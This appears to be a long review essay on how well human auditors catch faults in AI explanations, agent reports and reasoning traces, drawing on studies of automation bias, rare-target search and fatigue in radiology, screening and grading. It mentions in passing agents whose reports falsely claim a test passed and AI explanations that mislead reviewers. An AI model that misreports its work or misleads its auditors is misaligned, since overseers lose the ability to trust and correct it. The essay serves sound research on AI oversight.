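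Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely than unaided evaluators to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators made better decisions with AI than without it, whether they saw only its recommendation or also its written reasons. The written reasons made them agree with the AI more often but didn't further improve their decisions, so the additional agreements must have hurt about as often as they helped.

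An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that the AI's reasons made no significant difference on criteria with a factual answer. On matters of judgement, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts were no more resistant than anyone else. When the AI rejected a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more overruled it more often, but they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

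A later version of the work is less favourable to written reasons. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in this version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the reasons rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have kept. The two accounts disagree on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but in neither do the reasons improve on the bare recommendation.

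According to the draft, GPT-4 also produced its reasons the same way as its recommendations, by generating plausible text, so they gave no insight into how it had reached a verdict. An auditor can use the log to establish whether a command ran. But the auditor has to judge whether a shortcut was reasonable or a misleading sentence was an honest mistake, and the machine's reasons are likely to influence those judgements more than they should.

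Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied how people respond when an AI's explanation supports a wrong verdict. They asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Each person then saw an AI verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise the rating. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. It produced the deceptive ones by completing phrases such as "This is false because" for true headlines.

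A model's wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict accounts for about 70% of each total shift, which suggests that showing reviewers only the verdict, without the model's reasons, would leave most of the effect in place.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. The difference may partly reflect how far people could change their ratings, since someone who already believes a true headline can't shift much when an honest explanation confirms it.

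People were less persuaded by explanations whose reasons did not support the conclusion. However, those who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably better at resisting the false verdicts. The hard case is therefore a valid argument from false premises. A reasoning trace that moves logically from a wrong fact to a wrong answer has this structure, even when the model was not aiming to mislead. Confident wording, which made crowd workers less willing to flag errors, would presumably make such a trace even harder to challenge.

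Added text does not always influence people this much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the writing. Early signs suggested that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

### When reviewers overrule the machine

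*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Strasbourg, found something close to the opposite of automation bias. Four radiologists acted as second readers, each reviewing 220 women's mammograms, which a first reader had already marked. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes another radiologist. Every mark was a plain box, and the second readers knew its source only half the time.

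When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that second readers would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them the first reader was an AI raised the share of AI-first cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), because the AI marked more healthy tissue and the second readers did not remove all of those marks. They also dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer, but no correct findings by a human first reader. So the difference was partly a shift in criterion, with readers more willing to reject whatever the AI marked.

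One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, but the finding does little to promote the product. The unusually high share of cancers in the set may have made the readers more alert than they would be in routine screening.

The results might differ from Dratsch's because the readers had learned different things about the AI. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and Kim's saw five verified findings chosen to build trust. Sossavi's second readers got a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures. This gave them good reason to expect false marks, and they mainly corrected those.

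Some errors are also easier to recognize than others. Sossavi's readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. Sánchez hypothesizes that advice helps when a person can check it easily, as with a marked region, and less when checking it takes as much reasoning as the original problem. This would fit a trial he reviews in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult diagnostic cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who could not.

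Ease of checking could also explain why some explanations reduce the bias. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms in a simulation. On cases designed so that the AI's advice conflicted with the right answer, they showed automation bias 36% of the time without an explanation and about 17% with a map highlighting the parts of the image behind the AI's output. A highlighted region directs the reader to the evidence, whereas a reader can believe a paragraph of argument without looking at anything else. An agent's report could do something similar to the map by linking each claim to a line in the log. However, six readers at one centre are weak evidence for a general rule, and these experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate any one cause.

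Rejecting a machine's false marks does not help reviewers find the faults it missed. With AI and human first readers combined, the Strasbourg second readers reversed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A suspicious auditor may therefore be good at challenging the claims in an explanation and still overlook what is missing from it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

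An obvious remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's. Its suggestions would then not influence their first search, and they might have to abandon their written verdict to agree with it afterwards.

In Danry's experiment, all participants rated each headline before they saw the AI's verdict, and wrong verdicts still moved their ratings by as much as 1.72 points on a five-point scale. Recording a judgement first did not prevent the effect, and without a group that skipped this step, the experiment can't show whether it softened the effect. Danry and colleagues cite an earlier study of decisions about healthy food, in which restricting access to AI recommendations, so that people had to work things out for themselves, significantly reduced over-reliance. The participants found this more demanding. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own list of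 possible diagnoses before consulting an AI, but presents this as a proposal that still needs evaluation.

A related design withholds the recommendation. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who received evidence about the possible answers but no recommendation used that evidence more often than people who received a recommendation. This helps only when the evidence is sound, and on one question the evidence led many participants to the wrong decision. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing users the probability the system assigns to each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

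The stronger argument for recording a first verdict is that it lets an audit team separate the effect of the machine's advice from the auditor's own judgment, which a single final verdict combines. If the team has verdicts from before and after the advice on a set of items with known faults, it can count how often auditors dropped a correct flag because the advice contradicted it, and how often they caught a fault they had missed because the advice pointed it out. It can also calculate d′ and the criterion for both stages.

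The team could go further and investigate every flag from the first pass, even if the auditor later changed their mind. On the cancers that Taib's AI missed, this would have kept the hit rate at the unaided 71% instead of letting it fall to 39%. But it would also have kept more false alarms. Readers working alone flagged 79% of the harmless cases that the AI had marked, compared with 61% when they used the AI.

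Judging first also gives up the time the software saves. Kim's radiologists took 179 seconds to read a scan unaided, and a reader who judges first has to spend about that long before looking at the software's marks.

How well the remedy suits an audit depends on what the auditor is reading. With an agent's report, the auditor can read the log and write down what the agent did before reading the report. A machine monitor's verdict is just as easy to hold back. The remedy is harder to apply to a reasoning trace, because the argument for the answer is what the auditor is reviewing. The auditor can attempt the problem before opening the trace, but that works only if the auditor can solve it.

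## Why rare faults are missed more often

The experiments on reading AI explanations had a much higher share of faults than most audits will. In Zhou and colleagues' test, for example, nine in ten solutions were faulty. Among routine agent reports, the share could be one in a hundred or lower. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Rarity also lowers the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct.

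### Rare tools in cluttered bags

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the standard demonstration that people miss rare targets more often in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that resembled X-rayed luggage, with no time limit. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that they found about 93% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) gives the lower target frequency as 2% rather than 1%. The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare.

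A leading explanation is that when faults are rare, people stop looking sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a fault. An auditor who seldom finds anything might skim the second half of a long trace. They may also expect reports to be sound, so they notice an odd sentence about a test but assume there is an innocent reason for it.

These causes are hard to tell apart from flags alone. Suppose reviewer A from the earlier example, who catches 84% of faults and flags 16% of sound items, starts reading only half of each explanation. If the faults and the passages that cause false alarms are spread evenly through the text, A's hit rate falls to about 46% and the false alarm rate to 8%. The criterion, c, rises from 0 to about 0.75, while d′ drops from 2 to 1.3. An audit team might see the higher c and tell A to flag more readily, when A needs to read to the end. A record of reading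 time or scrolling would help distinguish the two.

Researchers still disagree about how much early stopping matters. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not explain the effect in dynamic search. But written explanations stay still, and a reader has many chances to stop early in a long one. In simple laboratory tasks, people also miss some targets because they have pressed "no" so often that they press it again before they can stop themselves. Such slips should matter less for an auditor who has to write a verdict.

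How often each kind of target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from an airport-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which may account for some of the gap. So frequent small arithmetic slips may not keep auditors alert to deliberate deception.

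### Cancers slipped into a hospital's workload

Testing whether experts show the effect in their real jobs is difficult because researchers cannot control how many of a clinic's patients have cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 known cases into the normal workload of an urban hospital's breast-screening service. Fifty mammograms showed cancers, some of which an earlier reader had missed. The other 50 came from women who stayed cancer-free for at least two years afterwards.

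The researchers gave the cases invented names and spread them over nine months, which limited the rise in the share of mammograms showing cancer to about 1%, from about 0.3%. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years' experience. They had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an inserted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

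| | Normal screening (about 1% cancers) | Study session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Of the differences in missed cancers and false alarms, only the first is statistically clear. With only 50 cases of each kind, the lower d′ could easily be due to chance, and pooling 14 readers would tend to reduce d′ anyway. The rise of 0.44 in c is less easily explained by chance, so the radiologists seem mainly to have required more evidence or stopped searching sooner.

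The 15 cancers that radiologists missed during normal screening were detectable. In the later session, all six readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The session differed from normal work in more than prevalence, though. The radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect anyone's care. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. This argument addresses carelessness, but not the possibility that the radiologists flagged more freely in the study simply because a false alarm would not send a woman for more tests, as it would in the clinic.

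Wolfe suggests that rarity might cause perhaps half of the errors in cancer screening, though this is a plausible guess, not a measurement. Auditors in a live audit would also face rare faults, and their flags would also have consequences, so the 30% miss rate is the more relevant of the two for them, even if rarity explains only part of it.

### What 29 publications show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each was between a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials contained a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

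For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), a large shift toward caution when targets were rare. The sign is negative because the rare condition was subtracted from the common one. For d′, g was 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so there was no reliable change. Reviewers of rare faults therefore seem more reluctant to flag items, with no consistent loss in their ability to tell targets from other items. Because g measures the shift against the variation between people, it can't show how many more targets they miss. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more.

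The shift grew with the gap in prevalence, and professionals did not differ detectably from novices. However, most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates of 2% to 5%. Few used rates below 1%, which many audits for serious misconduct would probably involve.

Feedback after every trial made the shift larger by 0.97 standard deviations, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Caruso and colleagues reason that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "nothing there" was the right answer, which strengthens the habit of saying so. If this explanation is correct, laboratory studies with constant feedback overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right.

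Smaller studies also tended to report larger criterion shifts, which is a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues attribute this mainly to real differences between the experiments. They may be right, but the pattern would look similar if journals had not published small studies with weak results. The analysis also excluded more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because of missing data. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The range that the researchers predict for future studies, −3.50 to −0.10, is entirely negative but ends close to zero.

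### When rarity makes people flag more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become less common or paid them to keep their standard constant. This widening of a category as clear examples become rarer is known as prevalence-induced concept change.

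One of the seven experiments used text. Eighty-four students, acting as members of an ethics board, approved or rejected 240 research proposals averaging about 25 words each. At first, a third of the proposals were unethical. For half of the students, that share gradually fell to about 4%. By the end, those students were rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching while telling them it relieves itching. Students who kept seeing the original mix did not change in this way. The answer key was the average rating from online workers, so the "right" answer for an ambiguous proposal was only general opinion.

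Feedback helps determine whether people apply a stricter or looser standard when targets are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that when people learned after each dot whether they were right, they became less willing to say "blue" if blue dots were rare. Without feedback, someone who keeps answering "no" can't tell whether targets are rare or their own standard is too strict, and may relax it.

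Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split when people searched for the letter T among Ls. Either 80% or 20% of the displays contained a T. When Ts were rarer, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or in search time on those displays, but they raised more false alarms when Ts were rarer.

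The opposite shift, in which people become more willing to flag items, is less reliable than the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which removing feedback stopped people from becoming more cautious about flagging but did not reliably make them more willing to flag. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, online volunteers who judged skin lesions without feedback became slightly more willing to flag them, but the change was not statistically significant.

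### Which shift to expect from auditors

Auditors seldom learn whether they were right, so one who passes a misleading trace may never find out. This lack of feedback seems to favour a wider idea of what counts as a fault. *When experience does not promote expertise*, which tested security professionals on fake identity documents, explains that feedback is generally lacking because human screeners would not be needed if someone already knew the right answer to each case.

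Radiologists get only partial feedback, but those in Evans's study still missed more cancers during normal work. They knew from experience that cancers were rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) concludes from a review of earlier work that knowing the base rate can produce the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. An auditor whose colleagues say that nearly all reports are sound knows much the same thing.

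Caution about reporting a target can also persist after targets become common again. In the same paper, novices sorted white blood cells into normal cells and blast cells, which can be a sign of leukaemia. Twelve novices started with feedback, and their criterion rose when blast cells became rare. In the next round, half of the cells were blasts again, but the novices received no feedback, and their criterion stayed high, at about 0.9. Training auditors with feedback on mostly sound explanations could therefore leave them too reluctant to report faults in a later batch that contains many.

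Partial feedback might also make auditors less willing to flag faults. If a team investigates what auditors flag but never rechecks what they pass, auditors learn about their false alarms but not their misses. When faults are rare, even a good auditor's flags will mostly be false alarms. No experiment described here tested this arrangement. Planting faults would let auditors learn about some of their misses.

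The effect of rarity also depends on how clearly the fault is defined. Claiming that a test passed when the log shows it failed is clearly a fault, so auditors who know such claims are rare are more likely to stop checking the log than to widen the category. Judging whether a summary is "misleading" is more like the students' judgements about ethics, and an auditor who has seen no serious deception for weeks may start to flag ordinary vagueness. The same person could miss more false claims and object to more harmless wording.

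Data from Park and colleagues' crowd workers can illustrate how much these shifts might matter. Each worker judged only one chain, so they could not learn how common errors were. The table keeps their d′ values fixed and moves the criterion by 0.44 in each direction, first toward caution, to match the size of the change in Evans's radiologists.

| | As measured | More cautious | Readier to flag |
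|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions caught | 69% | 52% | 83% |
| Omissions caught | 39% | 24% | 57% |
| Sound chains flagged | 15.5% | 7% | 28% |
| Share of flags correct if 1% of chains contain a contradiction and the rest are sound | 4% | 7% | 3% |

These figures are illustrative, and the last column is probably too optimistic because the opposite shift is usually weak. But they show why a hit rate from an experiment with many faults may not carry over to an audit. The cautious reviewer misses about three-quarters of omissions, yet a larger share of that reviewer's flags is correct, so a team that judges auditors by how often their flags are correct could mistake the change for an improvement.

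### Tests with email and AI reviewers

Screening email for attacks is more like auditing text than reading mammograms is. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave people simulated clerical work with 300 email exchanges, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell increasingly steeply as attacks became rarer. Each person at that rate received only three attacks, so the experiment is weak evidence about how any individual would perform. People doing clerical work may also pay less attention to attacks than auditors pay to faults. Still, the result suggests that the low-prevalence effect is not confined to pictures, although Levari's ethics experiment found the opposite shift with short texts.

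*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on AI-written drafts. The reviewer, a Claude Sonnet model, could look up one line of a company's financial statement at a time. Its instructions priced each lookup at 3 minutes and each error that escaped at 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only when

share of drafts with an error > cost of a full check / cost of a missed error = 27 / 600 = 4.5%

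When the researchers told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In almost every review, however, it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the break-even point. Checking nothing is an extreme form of stopping early, but it was reasonable given the prices in the instructions. In a separate test, reviews with no lookups caught none of the errors, those with one lookup caught 32%, and those with nine caught all of them.

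An employer who rewards auditors for speed gives them a similar reason to skip checks when faults are rare, though the experiment doesn't show that people would switch so abruptly. Whether a full check is worthwhile also depends heavily on the time lost to a missed fault. By the same formula, if a missed fault wasted 1,000 hours instead of 10, a full check would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.045%, or about one draft in 2,200.

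## How accuracy changes with hours of reviewing

Auditors may catch fewer faults the longer they review. In laboratory monitoring tasks, people detect less as time passes, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement and have been producing for more than 75 years. The effect was milder in the largest studies of people at work, where specialists who read long runs of mammograms at their own pace became more reluctant to flag anything but missed at most slightly more cancers.

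### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were failing to spot German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he recreated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move round a white background like a clock hand and had to report its rare double jumps. In his results, published in 1948, detection dropped steeply during the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

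*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect. If a phone call can restore performance, the observers had probably not exhausted their ability to see the jumps.

The steep early drop is also a group average. Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow the group's smooth curve. An audit team therefore can't use the curve to decide when a particular auditor should stop.

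### Why detection falls

Early researchers mostly counted missed signals. Those counts can't show whether observers became worse at telling signals from noise (a lower d′) or needed more evidence before reporting a signal (a higher criterion). Donald Broadbent argued in 1961 that the criterion rose, and an experiment he published with Margaret Gregory in 1963 supported him. Also in 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported that d′ fell.

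Pace may be one reason the results differ. Observers in the Mackworth and Taylor experiment responded about every five seconds, and those in Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less often. But Broadbent and Gregory also found no loss of d′ in a faster test in 1965, so pace may not be the full explanation.

In the late 1970s, Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments and concluded that d′ fell only when items came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his own test, people heard 30 tones a minute and listened for a slightly louder one. Their d′ declined, but it held steady when the tones came half as often, or when the target was a tone inside a burst of noise, which listeners could recognize without remembering earlier sounds. Hits and false alarms both fell in every version, as they would if listeners were becoming more cautious.

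A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that the loss of d′ was much more general. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies, and d′ fell in the great majority, including some with slow tasks. Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of this apparent loss was an artifact of the shortage of false alarms that Skinner and Giesbrecht warn about.

Thomson's group tested the argument by asking people to watch a stream of words and pick out the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, the other words included animals without four legs, which were similar enough to the targets to cause false alarms. Across all the words, d′ appeared to decline. In a comparison of only the four-legged animals and these similar words, the criterion had risen but d′ had not changed. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier research.

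Observers may also stop paying attention for a while. During these lapses they produce neither hits nor false alarms, which looks like a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′. One recent method tries to separate lapses from real changes in criterion and d′ by comparing responses to signals of different strengths. Its first users found evidence for all three, but when another team applied it to a large existing dataset, lapses explained what had looked like a loss of d′.

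Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of d′ are artefacts, but that there are no grounds to reject all of them. The rise in the criterion is the more consistent finding. It may occur because observers start out expecting too many targets and respond less often as they learn the true rate, an explanation supported by an analysis of 30 published studies. Auditors could likewise become less ready to report faults over their first few hours if nearly every explanation turns out to be sound. Some of what looks like tiredness would then be caution they learned because faults are rare.

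### Pace, memory and brief signals

A fast pace that the observer doesn't control and comparisons from memory are two of the features most closely linked to a loss of d′, the ability to tell signals from noise. Faint targets and lack of sleep make the decline worse. Brief signals matter because an observer who looks away misses them for good. Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay in view.

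Performance seems to decline when tasks are either too demanding or not demanding enough. Hard tasks may use up attention, while dull ones may let the mind wander. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined at low and high mental load but not at moderate load, though this result does not always replicate. Letting people control the pace can help.

An auditor reading a finished trace avoids several of these hazards, because the text stays on the screen and the auditor chooses when to move to the next item. The auditor must still remember earlier steps, since a claim in step 40 may contradict one in step 3. With an agent's report beside its log, the auditor can do at least part of the task by comparing things in view. Watching an agent's commands scroll past as it works is much more like Mackworth's test, because the agent sets the pace and a suspicious line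 can disappear from view.

### Two hundred mammograms in a row

English breast screening offers a good test of whether the laboratory results hold in real work, because two specialists read every woman's mammograms. If readers miss more cancers late in a batch, having the second reader work through the batch backwards should help, because each reader would be fresh for the cases the other reached last. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in a randomized trial at 46 centres with 1,194,147 women.

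Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Earlier records had suggested a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, but the trial makes even that small gain unlikely. Second readers could often look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres whose systems hid that decision.

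The trial provides less evidence about long sessions, because half of the batches contained 35 cases or fewer, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. But the performance of Mackworth's observers had already declined steeply by then, so a similar decline should have been visible in the trial.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, reanalyzed the trial's records to study longer runs. They joined batches that the same specialist had read with no break of 20 minutes or more. Their analysis covered 1,069,566 women, 360 readers and runs of up to 200 consecutive cases, about two hours' work at the median pace of 36 seconds per case.

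The hit rate showed no reliable change over those 200 cases. The share of women whom readers wanted to recall for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. In a programme that screens two million women a year, that difference would amount to 28,400 unnecessary recalls.

Recall also fell during sessions when readers went through the lists in reverse, which suggests that the decline did not occur because the women at the end were easier to judge. The decline appeared at every session length, so it did not come from mixing fast readers who recalled few women and worked for a long time with slower readers who stopped early.

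Breaks partly restored readers' initial recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% when the analysis also included sessions that followed shorter breaks. Rested readers were therefore more likely to recall a woman, but they were not detectably better at finding cancer.

### One change in criterion, two results

Norwegian radiologists' results looked a little worse. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists to estimate how performance changed with a case's position in a batch. A batch ended when the radiologist took a break of at least 15 minutes.

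| | 10th case | 200th case |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 88.6% | 84.8% |
| False alarm rate | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| d′ | 2.83 | 2.80 |
| c | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. Discriminability hardly changed while the criterion rose by 0.16, so greater caution can explain almost all of the decline in the hit rate. By the 200th case, radiologists found 0.4 fewer cancers and raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings.

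The absolute hit rates are too high because the study counted a cancer as a healthy case if both readers missed it. Cancers were also unusually common among the first three cases in a batch, probably because colleagues had alerted readers to suspicious ones. Backmann and colleagues excluded those three positions from their estimates, but such alerts could still leave fewer cancers to find later.

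The drop in English recall corresponds to a similar change in the threshold for flagging. Nearly all recalled women are healthy, so the recall rate can stand in roughly for the false alarm rate:

z(4.66%) − z(3.24%) = −1.68 − (−1.85) = 0.17

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also found that the criterion rose without a matching change in d′. A stricter criterion with the same d′ should lower the hit rate, so the steady English hit rate is puzzling.

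Their explanation is that the number of cancers missed when readers become stricter depends on how strict they were at the start. English readers may recall so many women with only faint signs of disease that becoming stricter mostly excludes healthy women. If Norwegian readers start out stricter, the same change could make them miss more cancers. This is possible, but early in a session Norwegian readers flagged about 5% of healthy women and English readers about 4%, so the Norwegians do not look stricter at the start. The comparison is rough because a flag in Norway leads to a discussion between readers, and the two countries screen different populations at different intervals.

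The English study may also have been unable to detect a small loss. Its odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, or 40 such steps, that is a fall of about 8% (0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 0.92), with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. In Norway, detections fell by about 10% between the 10th and 200th cases, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000 readings. The two countries' results are therefore compatible with the same small loss, and there may be no difference to explain.

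### From images to arguments

Unlike many auditors, these specialists could look at a case for as long as they needed and choose when to take a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that they saw no vigilance decrement partly because the specialists had this control and wanted to find disease.

A quota could remove some of the protection that comes from working at one's own pace. In an airport study, 22 baggage screeners showed little sign of decline when bags arrived at a low or moderate rate, but their detection worsened over time when the rate was high. An auditor who has to finish 60 explanations an hour may likewise resemble the laboratory observers more than the radiologists, even if the auditor controls when to move to the next page.

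Radiologists also spend only a small part of their working time on screening. Readers in the English trial examined a median of 5,640 cases each in about a year. At an average of 69 seconds per case, that is roughly 108 hours, or three working weeks. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Norwegian breast radiologists spent 9% of their working time on screen-reading in 2024. Neither group's results can show how full-time auditing affects accuracy.

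Reading faster is also likely to reduce an auditor's accuracy more than a mammogram reader's. Experts can sense that something is wrong with a mammogram in as little as a quarter of a second, and this first impression guides their search. A long argument gives no such first impression. Mammogram readers in England cut their time per case by a quarter with little or no loss of hits. Suppose that reviewer A from the earlier examples saves the same time by leaving a quarter of each explanation unread. If faults are spread evenly through the text, A's hit rate drops from 84% to about 66%. The drop would be smaller for an auditor who speeds up through practice, so a team needs to know whether its auditors are getting faster through practice or by skipping text.

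Reading breast MRI is closer to auditing explanations than reading mammograms is, since each scan contains more images. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI*, readers of larger batches raised fewer false alarms but tended to miss more cancers. Overall accuracy tended to worsen in batches of more than 50 scans. The researchers suggest that the extra images tire readers sooner.

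### Hours of grading and reasoning

Grading student work is a better match for auditing, because graders have to follow what someone has written and decide what is wrong with it. *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023) found that work graded later at a large US public university received lower marks and harsher comments. Georgetown University's *Unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference in marks at 3 to 4 points out of 100.

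Canvas, the university's grading software, sorts submissions by surname, so students with surnames late in the alphabet were usually graded last and got lower marks. When graders chose to work from Z to A, students with early surnames got the lower marks instead, so differences between the students are unlikely to explain the result.

The graders seem to have moved in the opposite direction from the radiologists, finding more to criticize as they went on. They may have become better at spotting mistakes, or simply less generous. Pei and colleagues favour the explanation that grading quality declined, because students whose work was graded later were more likely to ask for a regrade. But students with lower marks have more reason to complain even when the marks are right. Without an independent correct mark for each piece of work, we can't distinguish a change in d′ from a change in criterion.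 The records do suggest that an auditor could become harsher over a session in judging what is "misleading" while becoming slower to report a rare, clear-cut fault.

Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014), in *A Study on The Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters*, compared 72 raters scoring spoken English tests under four schedules. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded responses, of which 5,446 already had an agreed "true" score, which made it possible to check their accuracy. Ling and colleagues report that raters on shorter shifts or in shorter sessions were on average more accurate, more consistent and more productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift divided into three two-hour sessions.

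Accuracy was high overall, so long sessions did not make the scores useless. The experiment tested only four schedules, so it can't show that two hours is the ideal session length. But it is the most direct evidence here that hours of judging what people say can reduce accuracy, even among trained raters. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, test raters on evening shifts were slightly less accurate than those on day shifts. Fatigue may have contributed, especially for raters with another job, but evening shifts were also shorter and gave raters less uninterrupted practice.

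Studies of long exams give more encouraging results for sustained reasoning. For *Test length and cognitive fatigue* (2009), Ackerman and Kanfer had 239 first-year students take test sessions of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. *Investigating the Effects of Exam Length on Performance and Cognitive Fatigue* cites their work as evidence that longer tests do not tire students enough to hurt performance. In its own 100-question exam, students did at least as well on the second 50 questions as on the first, although one reported being too "burnt out" to focus by the last pages.

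Feeling tired is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy someone has lost. But students have a personal stake in every exam question and know each one needs an answer. An auditor may read for hours without finding anything that needs a response, and then has to notice the one explanation that does. The questions in the second half of the exam may also have been easier, and students may not have answered the questions in order.

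Much of the research on proofreading, a similar task in which people search long texts for occasional errors, compares reading on screen with reading on paper. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022) reviewed 26 such experiments. Most dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and the participants were mainly university students. Task length varied widely between experiments, so comparing their results would be a poor way to estimate how accuracy changes with time.

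An audit team could measure how its own auditors' accuracy changes over a day by giving them explanations in random order, with known faults spread evenly across the day. It could then compare d′ and the criterion in the first and last hours. Random order matters because teams often sort their work by date, source or apparent risk. If the riskiest explanations come first, auditors may flag fewer in the afternoon only because fewer faults remain.

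## What floods of false alarms do to security analysts

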